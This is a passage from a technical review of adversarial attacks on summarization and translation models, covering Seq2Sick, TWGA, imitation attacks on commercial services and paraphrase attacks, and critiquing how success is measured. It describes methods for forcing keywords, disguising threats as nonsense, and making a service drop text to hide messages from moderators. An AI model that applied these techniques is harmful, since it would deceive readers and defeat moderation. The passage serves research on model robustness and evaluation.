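In the other two attacks, the source supports "police" but not "arrest". The altered Congo story has detectives entering a town, and the headline, "nordic police arrest ## in congo", makes a real error by reporting arrests that the source doesn't mention. These two attacks are invalid only if one keyword with a counterpart in the source is enough to disqualify the pair.

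The translation example with *Hund sitzt* (dog sits) is also mixed. The attack changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes", so *Hund* is a correct translation, but nothing in the English corresponds to *sitzt*.

Cheng and colleagues noticed the pattern. They write that the attack doesn't just replace a source word with the keyword, and that the words it inserts tend to occur alongside the keyword in the training data. They think the model has learned the association but fails to focus on the right part of the text. This is plausible for "arrest", since news stories about detectives and cops often report arrests. It is less convincing for "police", because a summarizer should have learned that detectives are police.

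Seq2Sick does the same to a transformer. In a sentence about a rescue package, it changed "package" to "Programs", and the French became *programmes de sauvetage*. Sadrizadeh and colleagues got *programme* into the French translation of the same sentence by editing "bureaucracy", and they point out that their edit is less related to the target. But this is one sentence, and they don't report how often their attack takes the same shortcut as Seq2Sick. Their attack's penalty for changing a single token is small, so it could write "war" into many of the English sentences to get *guerre*.

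### Why the sentiment and perplexity checks miss the problem

Cheng and colleagues tested whether their altered texts kept the original meaning by running 500 sentences from DUC2003 through an online sentiment classifier. The attack had changed the class of only 11 sentences (2.2%). They take this as proof that almost all the examples kept the same "semantic classification".

A sentiment classifier only judges whether a text is positive or negative. The Congo story is about equally neutral with Nordic detectives in it as with Congolese rebels, but it describes a different event. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) make a similar point in *Is BERT Really Robust?* about TextFooler, their attack on text classifiers. Replacing a word may preserve a review's sentiment but still change whether one sentence follows from another. If a child in a red hat is running, then "a kid is running" must be true,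 but "a girl is running" may not be.

The 2.2% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the classifier had two classes and put 99% of news sentences into one of them, two sentences picked at random would differ in class about 2% of the time, however little they had in common. Cheng and colleagues don't report how the classes were distributed, or whether the 500 sentences came from the keyword attack or the non-overlapping one.

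Their other check was perplexity, which rose on DUC2004 much as it did on DUC2003, from 121 to 199 with one keyword and to 385 with two. These figures are averages over all the words in a text, most of which the attack did not change, so they understate how improbable the altered words are. On DUC2003, one keyword raised perplexity from 102 to 160. Over 35.5 words, that makes the whole text about $(160/102)^{35.5}$, or 8 million, times less probable. The attack changed 2.25 words on average, so each change made the text roughly a thousand times less probable.

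Even a perfectly fluent altered source can produce an invalid success. "Policeman arrests protesters" reads as smoothly as "policeman helps protesters" but means something different. To find invalid successes, someone has to check whether the altered source contains the keyword's meaning, as *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* suggested in 2019.

### Counting invalid successes with a dictionary

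Wu and colleagues ran such a check in 2024. They trace the problem to what they call the label-preserving assumption, which is that the altered source means the same as the original, so the original's reference translation can still be used to identify wrong words in the output. The assumption is reasonable for an image that looks the same after the attack, but much riskier for a text in which the attacker can replace any word.

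They used a bilingual dictionary to check the insertion attacks described earlier, along with removal attacks on the same transformer and 1,418 sentences. They counted a successful insertion as invalid if the altered source contained a dictionary translation of the target word and the original did not. For removals, a success was invalid if the original contained a translation of the target word and the altered source did not.

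| Goal | Attack | Success | Invalid share of successes | Success without invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| | TextFooler variant | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler variant | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
| | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Seq2Sick succeeded on about 839 sentences, but 371 of those successes were invalid, leaving 468. So the true success rate for inserting one random word was closer to a third than to three fifths.

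For removal, more than 60% of each attack's successes were invalid. Targeted Flips, from *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020), cannot write the target or its synonyms into the source, but it can still delete the word whose translation is supposed to change.

Most of the random attack's apparent success came from replacing the source word by chance, which shows how easy invalid removals are. The attack replaced 30% of the tokens, so it should have hit any given one-token word about 30% of the time, and words of several tokens more often. It made invalid removals in 34.5% of all sentences, close to this prediction.

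The 33% for Seq2Sick is still an estimate. A dictionary entry for the Chinese word for police might well leave out "detectives", and Wu and colleagues don't say whether their test matched inflected forms such as "slept". Gaps like these make the test accept invalid cases. But the test can also reject real errors, because it checks only whether the source contains a translation of the target, not whether the model put the target in the right place or used it in the right sense.

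The 44% also may not apply to the 2018 LSTMs, which Wu and colleagues didn't test. If it did, Seq2Sick's 100% success rate with one German keyword would drop to about 56%.

### Why the TextFooler variant almost never inserted a word

The TextFooler variant's 0.85% success rate amounts to about 12 sentences, three of them invalid. This rate depends heavily on how few replacements the attack allows, so it may not show that an attacker who preserves the source's meaning can hardly ever insert a chosen word.

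Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler to choose each replacement from the 50 words nearest the original word in a set of embeddings built for finding synonyms. It discards candidates whose cosine similarity to the original word is 0.7 or less, and those the tagger labels as a different part of speech. The altered text must also stay above a similarity threshold. Wu and colleagues don't restate the settings for their variant.

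With 50 candidates per word, TextFooler can make at most 1,500 different single replacements in a 30-word sentence, while Seq2Sick can make about 1.5 million. TextFooler also had to make the model output a random Chinese word using only near-synonyms, which a good model should translate in nearly the same way. The 0.85% success rate is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with more freedom.

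The same restrictions didn't prevent attacks from removing a chosen word from the translation, and the variant had the highest success rate of all at this. Replacing a source word with a near-synonym is often enough to change its translation, and the new translation may be correct.

### When the source changes and the model is still wrong

An attack can change the meaning of the source and still expose a real error. In an example from the *TransFool* paper, an English sentence calls Oregon the most eager participant in an experiment and says it is enlisting 5,000 drivers. TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French translation left out "the most eager" and said that Quebec, which is part of the experiment, has 5,000 drivers. The original reference is no longer a correct translation of the changed sentence, but the model's output isn't either.

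On the same sentence, a version of Seq2Sick adapted to lower translation quality produced the altered source "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments". The French translation followed it almost word for word, with *GRATUIT* for "FREE". Measured against the original reference, this would count as severe damage, though the model had mostly just translated a nonsensical source. Across three language pairs, the altered sources for the Marian models had an average similarity to the originals of 0.67 to 0.75 with Seq2Sick and 0.84 to 0.88 with TransFool.

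Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, tried to separate the two cases automatically. They built on a test from 2021 by Zhang and colleagues, who translated each source text into the other language and back. If $\hat{x}$ is what comes back from the original source $x$, and $\hat{x}'$ is what comes back from the altered source $x'$, the damage is

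$$d = \frac{\text{sim}(x, \hat{x}) - \text{sim}(x', \hat{x}')}{\text{sim}(x, \hat{x})}$$

where "sim" is the BLEU score between two texts. The test compares the altered source with its own round trip, so it doesn't need the original reference. If the attack writes in "sleeping" and the model translates it correctly, "sleeping" should come back and the score should barely change.

In a round-trip test, the model that translates the output back into the source language can also make mistakes. In one example from Lai and colleagues, an edit changed "huge" to "light" in a Chinese sentence. The English translation was good, but the translation back into Chinese was poor, so the test counted the return translator's error against the model being attacked. To catch such cases, they add a second round trip that starts from the attacked model's output. If that text comes back with little change, the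 return translator was probably not at fault the first time.

This helps with attacks that ruin a whole translation, but it is too coarse to catch a change to a single keyword. Changing "helps" to "arrests" in the nine-word sentence about the policeman gives a BLEU score of 0.75. The damage is 0.25 compared with a perfect round trip, but Lai and colleagues required more than 0.5 in their English-to-German experiments, so their test would miss the kind of error that a keyword attack aims for.

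### A task that leaves the target word alone

Wu and colleagues changed the task instead. The attacker is given a word in the source, such as "working", and must remove its translation from the output without changing the word itself. Because "working" is still in the source, an output that doesn't translate it is more likely to be wrong.

Two further conditions cover exceptions to this rule. All the dictionary translations of the word must be missing from the output, because an edit elsewhere in the sentence could make a different one correct. For "working", the model might switch from *gongzuo* to *zuoyong* (to have an effect), which could be correct in the new context. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, since a word surrounded by gibberish may not have a definite meaning to translate.

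For this task they designed the Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack, or TWGA. Instead of moving embeddings and rounding them, as Seq2Sick does, TWGA adjusts the probabilities of all the possible words at each position. It keeps a table $P$ with a row for every source token and a column for every token in the vocabulary. At the start, each row has a positive number in the column of the original token and zeros everywhere else. The attack turns the rows into probabilities with

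$$\Gamma_{i,j} = \frac{\exp((P_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp((P_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/\tau)}$$

where $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest entry dominates. This is the softmax function with noise added. Suppose a row has three entries, 2, 0 and 0, the noise is 0.3, −0.2 and 1.1, and $\tau$ is 1. The probabilities are about 72%, 6% and 22%. New noise gives a different mix, so the attack can draw many candidate sentences from one table. And because the probabilities change smoothly with the entries in $P$, it can improve the table by following a gradient.

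The loss is close to the reverse of Seq2Sick's. If $H$ is the set of tokens in the forbidden translations and $\Theta$ holds the logits at one output position, that position adds

$$\sum_{h \in H} \max\Big(\Theta_h - \max_{t \notin H} \Theta_t + \mu,\; 0\Big)$$

Suppose *gongzuo* is a single token with a logit of 5, the best permitted token has a logit of 3, and the margin $\mu$ is 1. The loss from *gongzuo* is then 3, and it reaches zero when *gongzuo*'s logit is 1 below the best permitted token's. Two language models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, add penalties for improbable sentences. Finally, the attack picks the most probable token at every position except the target word's, and tries up to 100 draws of noise until one works.

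### How often TWGA removed a translation

Wu and colleagues picked up to three target words per sentence and kept those the model translated correctly. That left 2,311 cases for an LSTM and 2,263 for the transformer, with sentences averaging 36 or 37 tokens. They ran the older attacks under the same rules and reversed Seq2Sick's objective so that it removed a word.

| Attack | Success, LSTM | Success, transformer | Edits per source token, transformer | Rated meaningful |
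|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWGA | 82.82% | 72.91% | 12.15% | 34% |
| Seq2Sick | 57.68% | 47.19% | 14.62% | 21% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.85% | 34.47% | 6.85% | 26% |
| TextFooler variant | 45.05% | 32.79% | 7.82% | 30% |
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 10.60% | 32.05% | not rated |

In almost three quarters of cases, TWGA made the transformer lose the translation of a word that was still in the source, with about four edits per sentence. Random replacement did this in about a tenth of cases, with more than twice as many edits. This is good evidence that an attacker with access to the model's weights can cause real errors, and that deleted source words don't fully explain the high removal rates. On a larger set of 53,834 cases from web pages, TWGA's success rate against the transformer was lower, at 57.87%.

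But these rates don't account for whether the altered sentence is meaningful. Wu and colleagues checked that separately by having people rate 100 of the transformer's sentences on which all the rated attacks had succeeded. For TWGA, the raters called 34% of the altered sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. Wu and colleagues stress that 94% were not meaningless, but that is a weaker requirement than their original condition that the altered sentence be meaningful.

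If the sample were typical, TWGA's success rate would fall from 72.91% to about 25% if only meaningful sentences counted, or to about 69% if mediocre ones also counted. The sample probably isn't typical, though, since sentences on which every attack succeeds are likely to be easier to attack.

Even when the attack leaves the target word unchanged, a missing dictionary translation isn't necessarily an error. If the target is "kick" and the attack changes "kick the ball" to "kick the bucket", a good translation needn't mention kicking. A model can also use a correct synonym that the dictionary doesn't list.

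The larger gap is that TWGA only removes words and doesn't choose what the model writes instead. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could insert a chosen word without first putting its meaning into the source. The best available figure for that is still the 33% left over from Seq2Sick's insertions.

That figure could be too low, because subtracting the invalid successes treats them all as failures. When inserting "sleeping" is enough to get *shuijiao*, the search doesn't have to find a subtler edit, even if one exists. The results for Targeted Flips suggest that this matters. Its valid removals came to 14.7% when it was allowed to delete the source word, but it succeeded 34.47% of the time when it wasn't. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different target words and different definitions of success. A direct test would rerun Seq2Sick's insertion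 attack with every dictionary translation of the target banned from the source, but Wu and colleagues didn't run one.

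## What it means to make the whole output different

In the non-overlapping attack, the attacker doesn't choose which words the model writes. Cheng and colleagues run the same search over embeddings as they do for keywords, but the goal is only to make the output differ from the original at every position.

### A loss with one term per word

Suppose the original output has $M$ words and $s_t$ is the word at position $t$. The attacker minimizes

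$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

Each term is the original word's logit minus the highest logit among all other words. The term is positive while the original word has the top logit, and it stops falling once that word's logit is $\epsilon$ below the highest. Any other word can replace the original, so keyword collisions can't occur and the loss needs no mask.

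The table reuses the logits from the earlier "troops leave" headline example and adds two invented edits to the source, with a margin of 1.

| Headline | Lead of "troops" at position 1 | Lead of "leave" at position 2 | Sum of leads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| troops leave | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 4 | 4 |
| police leave | 3 − 7 = −4 | 6 − 5 = 1 | −3 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| police arrest | 3 − 5 = −2 | 6 − 7 = −1 | −3 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

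The last two headlines have the same sum of leads, although "police leave" still has one of the original words in its old place. The floor prevents a large win at one position from offsetting a failure at another, so the search has to replace the original word at every position.

Making the whole output different is easier than it sounds because the decoder predicts each word from the words before it, so an edit that changes the first word of a headline also changes the logits at every later position.

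### The success rates

Cheng and colleagues attacked the same models and test sets as in the keyword experiments:

| Test set | Success | Words changed | Share of source words | BLEU of altered source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 86.0% | 2.17 | 7% | 0.828 |
| DUC2003 | 85.2% | 2.90 | 8% | 0.774 |
| DUC2004 | 84.2% | 2.50 | 7% | 0.816 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 89.4% | 3.5 | 30% | 0.349 |

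For summaries, changing two or three words in a text of 30 or more was usually enough. The translation result is much less impressive, because the captions average only 11.5 words. In one caption, the attack turned "A child is splashing in the water." into "A children is unionists in the water." If the full stop counts as a word, the BLEU score between those two sentences is 0.38, a little above the average for the captions.

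Cheng and colleagues describe the keyword attack as more challenging than the non-overlapping attack, but their results don't show this for a single keyword. Placing one keyword succeeded in 99.8% of the Gigaword texts with about as many changes as the non-overlapping attack, and in all of the captions with half as many. This makes sense because the keyword only has to appear at any one position, while the non-overlapping attack has to replace the original word at every position. On the captions, the non-overlapping attack was about as hard as placing two keywords, which succeeded 91.0% of the time with 4.0 changes.

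Its edits do seem to be less conspicuous. On DUC2003, the perplexity of the texts rose from 102 to 114. By the same calculation as before, the altered text is about 50 times less probable than the original, compared with 8 million times for one keyword. An attacker who doesn't need a particular word in the output has no reason to drag unrelated vocabulary into the source. (On DUC2004 the rise was larger, from 121 to 149.)

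### No shared words, or no shared positions

Cheng and colleagues use "entirely different" in two senses. When they introduce the goal, they write that the new output "shares no overlapping words" with the original. In the 2018 version, they also describe the goal as changing all the words in the output sentence. But their loss and their rule for counting successes only compare words at the same position.

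The first definition is stricter, because two texts can differ at every position and still have many words in common. In the example above, "leave troops" would reach the same loss of −2 as "police arrest".

The printed examples show how much this matters. These seven come from the two versions of the paper:

| Change to the source | Original output | New output | Words in both |
|---|---|---|---|
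| asia → lynn | asia 's leaders are a man of the world | a vision for the world | a, the, world |
| ordered → jean-sebastien | milosevic orders army back to barracks | nato may not attack kosovo | none |
| on → that, remains → becomes | floods on yangtze river continue | flooding in water recedes in river | river |
| investors → investment | us investors welcome thai economic reforms | u.s. investment in southeast asia to be boosted | none |
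| reassure → peacocks | russia s new prime minister says he has no plan (and so on) | new russian prime minister picks peacocks | new, prime, minister |
| comma → of | egypt begins shuttle diplomacy with syria | turkey holds up its rhetoric against syria | syria |
| child → children, splashing → unionists | Ein Kind im Wasser | Kinder sind in der Wasser (then a hyphen and an unknown-word marker) | Wasser |

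All seven pass the test by position, but only two pass the stricter one. The headline about Asia fails the stricter test because it keeps "a", "the" and "world", each four places earlier than in the original. The headline about investors passes both tests only because "us" and "u.s." are different strings. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of their successes share no words with the original, so their rates of 84% to 89% are upper limits on how often the attack achieves the goal as they first describe it.

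Whether the attack succeeds in the Russian example depends on how the model splits its text. With the possessive as a separate word, "prime" and "minister" are words 4 and 5 of the original headline and words 3 and 4 of the new one. If "russia's" were a single word, they would be words 3 and 4 in both headlines, and the attack would have failed.

An output can also pass by position without losing any of its meaning. Suppose the model had written "today milosevic orders army back to barracks". The extra word pushes all six original words one place to the right, so no position matches, and the attack counts as a complete success. The BLEU score between the two headlines is 0.81. (The trick fails only if the original has the same word twice in a row, because the doubled word then lands on itself.)

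Seq2Sick can't insert words into the source, but replacing a word can still lengthen the output. In the translation example, the model produced *in der* instead of the contraction *im*, which helped push *Wasser* from fourth position to fifth.

The test also excludes some harmful changes. If the model translated the sentence about the policeman with *verhaftet* (arrests) in place of *hilft* (helps) and changed nothing else, all the other positions would match and the attack would count as a failure. Yet Cheng and colleagues used this change to illustrate how one word can reverse the meaning of a translation.

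### What appears in place of the old output

In several of the examples, the new text is still accurate. The story about Egypt opens by mentioning Turkey's warlike rhetoric and then reports that Egypt has begun mediating between Turkey and Syria. When the attack replaced the comma between the two parts with "of", the model's headline changed from Egypt's mediation to Turkey's rhetoric, and both headlines are true. A summary has to leave out most of a story, so an attack can change it completely without introducing an error.

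The Milosevic example is similar. The source reports that he ordered most of his army's units back to barracks and that he may well avoid a NATO attack. The adversarial edit replaced the word "ordered", so it's no longer clear from the altered source that he ordered anything, and the model wrote a headline about the other half of the sentence. This is close to the invalid successes in the keyword attacks. According to *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a large change in the output reveals a weakness only if the edit hasn't changed what the output should be.

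Other examples are real errors. In one, the source text reported that Russia's new prime minister had picked an unusual way to reassure the nation, by announcing that he still had no plan for the economic crisis. The attack wrote "peacocks" into the text, and the new headline omitted the announcement and had him picking peacocks instead, which few readers would believe.

The most worrying case is the headline about American investment. The attack changed "investors" to "investment", an edit that looks like a slip, and the model generated a headline claiming that investment in Southeast Asia would be boosted. The story only reports that investors welcomed Thailand's efforts to revive its economy. The headline is fluent, believable and unsupported, much like the mistranslation that led to the 2017 arrest. The attacker didn't choose it, though. They could run the attack many times with different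 settings and keep the most damaging result, but they could only pick from the outputs the attack happened to produce.

The success rate therefore measures instability, or how easily a small edit changes the model's output. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often random changes of two or three words would do the same, so the rate lacks a baseline. This omission hardly matters for keyword attacks, because Wu and colleagues found that random replacement never produced the target word. But random changes are much more likely to produce a different word at every position than a specific target word.

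*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reports that small edits to an English sentence can produce a Chinese translation very different from the original one. Misspelling words produced 623 such translations, capitalizing words as in a title produced 270, and putting one random token in front of the sentence produced 1,307. Some of these translations repeated phrases, while others were relatively fluent. None of the edits used the model's gradients.

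Researchers call such cases hallucinations under perturbation, and the usual definition requires the translation to get worse as well as change. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) counts a case only if slightly altering the input leads to a translation of significantly lower quality. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses a numerical version of this test from a 2018 study by Lee and colleagues, in which the translation must have a BLEU score of at least 20 out of 100 before the change and at most 3 after it.

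The lower threshold would rule out the headline with "today" in front if the original headline was good, because most of its word sequences would still match the reference. The upper threshold rules out cases where the output was already poor, which probably includes "asia 's leaders are a man of the world". The test suits translation better than summarization, since a true headline about a different part of the story could also score below 3. The test also doesn't check whether the edit changed the meaning of the source, so it doesn't rule out invalid successes.

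### The same goal in TextAttack

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, later changed the goal again, describing it as an output that has no overlap with the correct answer (the "ground truth"). Cheng and colleagues had compared the new output with the model's original output.

The code of TextAttack, the toolkit with a black-box version of Seq2Sick, combines this comparison with the test by position. It splits both texts into words, cuts the longer one to the length of the shorter, and counts the positions where they differ. If $n$ is the length of the ground truth $v$ and $m$ the length of the new output $w$, the score is

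$$\frac{\#\{t \le \min(m, n) : w_t \neq v_t\}}{n}$$

An attack succeeds only if the score is 1. A new output shorter than the ground truth can never score 1, because the count is at most $m$ but is still divided by $n$.

If the original outputs in the table above were the ground truth, three of the seven examples would fail for this reason alone. "A vision for the world" would score 5/9, the peacock headline 6/16, and "nato may not attack kosovo" 5/6, even though it shares no words with the headline it replaced. "Today milosevic orders army back to barracks" would score 1.

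Capital letters cause another problem. According to its description, TextAttack's function for splitting text converts everything to lowercase, but the code doesn't. A model that wrote the same translation in capitals would therefore get a perfect score.

In TextAttack, the ground truth for translation is supposed to be the "target string", which in practice is usually a human reference translation. This can make the attack easier. Suppose the reference is "yugoslav leader sends army home" and the model writes "milosevic orders army back to barracks". The only word they share is "army", which is fourth in the reference and third in the model's output, so the two differ at every position before the attack begins. TextAttack can skip texts before attacking them, presumably for cases like this one. If the model had written "his army" instead of "army", the two would match only at the fourth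 position, and the attacker would just need to move or replace that one word.

TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* also lists a goal that tries to minimize the BLEU score between the translation and the reference. This avoids the problem of shifted words, because moving every word one place along would barely lower the score.

The black-box recipe under the Seq2Sick name uses the by-position goal. It measures a source word's importance by how much the score changes when an unknown-word marker replaces it, and tries up to 50 substitutes for each word. It never changes the same word twice, doesn't change common words such as "on", and limits the total edit distance to 30. The search also gets less information than the original attack, because the score depends only on the finished text. For example, an edit that brings a rival word from 5 logits behind to 1 behind lowers the white-box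 loss but leaves this score unchanged.

This recipe could not make most of the edits in the table. It doesn't treat a comma as a word, and "peacocks" is very unlikely to be among the 50 words most similar to "reassure". Its results, including those from tests on eight translation systems, are therefore weak evidence about the attack that Cheng and colleagues designed.

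## Whether attacks work on systems the attacker cannot inspect

Companies that run translation services keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker can't compute the models' gradients. The attacker can instead search using only the service's translations, as TextAttack's version of Seq2Sick does, or build the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the service. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues found that attacks transfer better if the attacker first trains that other model to copy the service.

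### Training a copy of the service

In "Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems" (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and collected the German translations. They then trained a separate transformer on each service's output to imitate that service. On a standard news test, Google scored 32.0 BLEU and its copy scored 31.5. The copies of Bing and Systran scored 0.5 and 0.2 points below the originals.

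The copies also worded their translations much as the services did. BLEU scores between each service's output and its copy's ranged from 65.6 to 69.0. For a rough comparison from another language pair, two transformers trained on the same data with different random starting weights scored 62.1 against each other.

The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture or training data of the service's model. Wallace and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to copy a transformer of their own. They used sentences from parliamentary debates, although the transformer had been trained on TED talks. The BLEU score between the two models' outputs was still 63.2.

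They estimated that collecting the German translations could cost as little as $10, by using a cheap cloud machine to enter sentences into a service's free web page. At official prices, the same translations would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. None of these figures includes the cost of training the copy.

### Turning a word into its opposite

An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute all the gradients a white-box attack needs. The attack closest to those of Ebrahimi and colleagues is the targeted flip, in which the attacker tries to replace one word of the translation with its antonym. Wallace and colleagues took 200 English news sentences and, in each German translation, picked a random word that had an antonym in a lexical database. They then tried to make the copy output the antonym instead.

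The search minimizes the antonym's log-loss at the position of the original word. It uses the HotFlip estimate to rank every replacement for each source token, runs the copy on the top 50 candidates at each position, and makes the single best replacement. It repeats these steps until the antonym appears. Wallace and colleagues write that checking at least ten candidates per position was critical, which fits the earlier evidence that the gradient gives only a rough estimate.

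They barred the attack from using the target word or any synonym listed in an English and a German database, because it could otherwise succeed by writing the antonym's meaning into the source. The ban includes German words because the copy uses one vocabulary for both languages. Without it, the attack could insert the German antonym into the English sentence, and the model could carry it over into the translation. The ban blocks the most obvious invalid successes, but not those that rely on related words missing from the databases.

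The last column below multiplies the success rate on the copy by the share of those successes that also worked on the real service:

| Service | Success on the copy | Tokens changed | Transfer to the service | Success from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | about 18% |

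Out of 200 sentences, that comes to about 38 for Google, 19 for Bing and 35 for Systran. The success rates on the copies are much higher than those Ebrahimi and colleagues reported, but Wallace and colleagues didn't require the rest of the translation to stay intact.

Some attacks probably fail on the real services because even a good copy often words a sentence differently from the service. The word that the attack learned to flip may then not be in the service's translation.

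The hand-picked examples are more alarming than the average results. In one, a person calls for help in extreme heat, and raising the temperature in the English text by 2°F made Google's German translation give it as 22°C, a mild temperature. In another, a small edit changed Systran's translation so that the speaker was happy rather than gloomy about Hong Kong joining China. Google drew criticism in 2019 for making nearly the same mistake without an attack.

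The published rates count one attempt per sentence. But an attacker who can query a service to copy it can also query it to check whether an attack works, and discard the failures. If each attempt on Google had an independent 22% chance of transferring, at least one of five would transfer 71% of the time. Attempts on the same sentence probably tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower. But an attacker who is free to choose the sentence could move on to another.

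### How much the copy helps

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues attacked a transformer of the same type trained on the original human translations instead of Google's. Attacks on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the copy. They don't say which attack they used, but "about half" fits the 17.5% transfer rate of their nonsense attack, described below, better than the 22% of the targeted flips. Either way, copying the service at least roughly doubled the transfer rate, and an attacker who had never sent Google a sentence would still have succeeded occasionally.

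Building attacks on a copy of the target helped more in a test on the researchers' own models. These attacks transferred to the original 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% for attacks between two models trained on separate halves of the same data.

This suggests that a service could protect itself by being harder to copy. Wallace and colleagues propose a defence in which the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those that differ too much from its usual one. From the rest, it picks the translation that would push a copy's weights in the direction most different from the one the usual translation would. The strongest version reduced transfer from 38% to 27%. The defence also makes the service slower and its translations slightly worse. In one setting, the service lost 0.8 BLEU points and the copy lost 1.8.

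### Hidden threats and vanishing text

Wallace and colleagues tried three other goals, one of which was to find nonsense that a service translates as a threat. The attacker starts with a plain English threat and keeps replacing tokens as long as the copy's German translation does not change. This was possible for about 90% of the 200 news sentences, with roughly a third of the tokens changed. The attacks transferred to Google 17.5% of the time, to Bing 14.5% and to Systran 11.0%.

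Here the attacker controls a complete sentence, which no keyword attack achieved. The task is much easier, though, because the attacker starts with the English for the desired output and only has to disguise it. The disguise can also be thin. In a bomb threat that worked on Google, the scrambled English still contains "going" and a stretched version of "bomb", so a suspicious reader might guess the meaning.

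In the other two attacks, the attacker searches for a phrase that works on any sentence by averaging the gradient over a batch of sentences. Appending a single German word seven times made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its original ones, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between them. Appending seven random tokens instead left the score at about 60.

The second phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and whatever followed it. Wallace and colleagues combined ten harmless encyclopedia-style openings with ten endings that resembled secret messages, such as a time for a revolution to begin. In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing's German translation contained only the opening, sometimes followed by punctuation. Someone could use such a phrase to hide a message from a moderator who reads only the translation.

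That is far more reliable than the targeted flips, even though one phrase had to work for every sentence. Removing text seems easier than choosing what replaces it, as it was for Ebrahimi and colleagues. The comparison is loose, though, because Wallace and colleagues tried the phrase on only one service and report no results for random phrases as a baseline.

### A test that charges the attacker for changing the source

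Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, asked whether an attack does more damage to the translation than to the source. They tested eight publicly available systems that translate English into German, Czech or Chinese, using 1,418 news sentences. (Three of the eight are the same multilingual model with different output languages.)

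They measured similarity with chrF, which is like BLEU but compares short sequences of characters, so "helped" gets partial credit for "helps". Let $s(a, b)$ be the similarity between two texts, from 0 to 1. If $x$ is the source and $\hat{x}$ the altered source, $y$ a human translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the system's translations before and after the attack, the score is

$$S = 1 + \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)} - \big(1 - s(x, \hat{x})\big)$$

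An attack passes if $S$ is above 1. Suppose an attack lowers the output's similarity to the human translation from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 15%, and the altered source has a similarity of 0.90 to the original, a loss of 10%. Then $S$ is 1.05 and the attack passes. If the output's similarity drops only to 0.57, a loss of 5%, $S$ is 0.95 and the attack fails.

This subtraction is unreliable with raw chrF scores because their scale differs between languages. For one pair of sentences about security at an Afghan election, the score was 0.61 in English, 0.65 in German, 0.58 in Czech and 0.13 in Chinese. Merkhofer and colleagues therefore scored many random pairs of text fragments in each language and matched the scores by rank. For example, they converted the Chinese score that only 1% of Chinese pairs exceed to the English score that only 1% of English pairs exceed. Without this calibration, some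 attacks passed only because the scales differed.

Merkhofer and colleagues' attack draws on 2.3 million paraphrases from a public database. It generates up to 1,000 rewordings of a sentence, has the system translate them all, and picks the one that best combines a small change to the source with a large change to the output. It needs no gradients. They compared it with TextAttack's version of Seq2Sick, and ran both attacks with and without a human reference translation. An attacker without a reference can only compare the new output with the system's original output.

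The table shows how often each attack passed with calibrated scores, averaged over all sentences. Attacks on each of the eight systems can be transferred to the other seven, which gives 56 combinations.

| Attack | Tried on | Passed with references | Passed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | the system used to build it | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Paraphrase | another system | 16 of 56 | 2 of 56 |
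| Paraphrase, built on seven systems | the eighth system | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| TextAttack's Seq2Sick | the system used to build it | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| TextAttack's Seq2Sick | another system | 3 of 56 | 8 of 56 |

TextAttack's Seq2Sick lowered the translation quality of all eight systems, but on seven of them it changed the source more than it damaged the translation. Measured without reference translations, the damage still exceeded the change on 34% of sentences for the system the attack was built on and 31% for other systems, so its edits seem to depend little on the system under attack.

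*TransFool* reports the same pattern for the gradient-based version of Seq2Sick, adapted to damage translations. The attack halved the BLEU score for 24% to 36% of sentences, depending on the language, when run directly on the multilingual model mBART50, and for 24% to 32% when the examples were built on a different model. An edit that turns the source into nonsense will harm almost any system's translation, so good transfer may mean that an attack mostly spoils the source.

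### Why references and ensembles help

Without a reference translation, an attacker can see that the output has changed but not whether it has become worse, so replacing a correct word with an equally correct synonym looks like success. Merkhofer and colleagues suggest that the attack may also change parts of the translation that were already wrong, which does little further damage and is specific to one system's mistakes.

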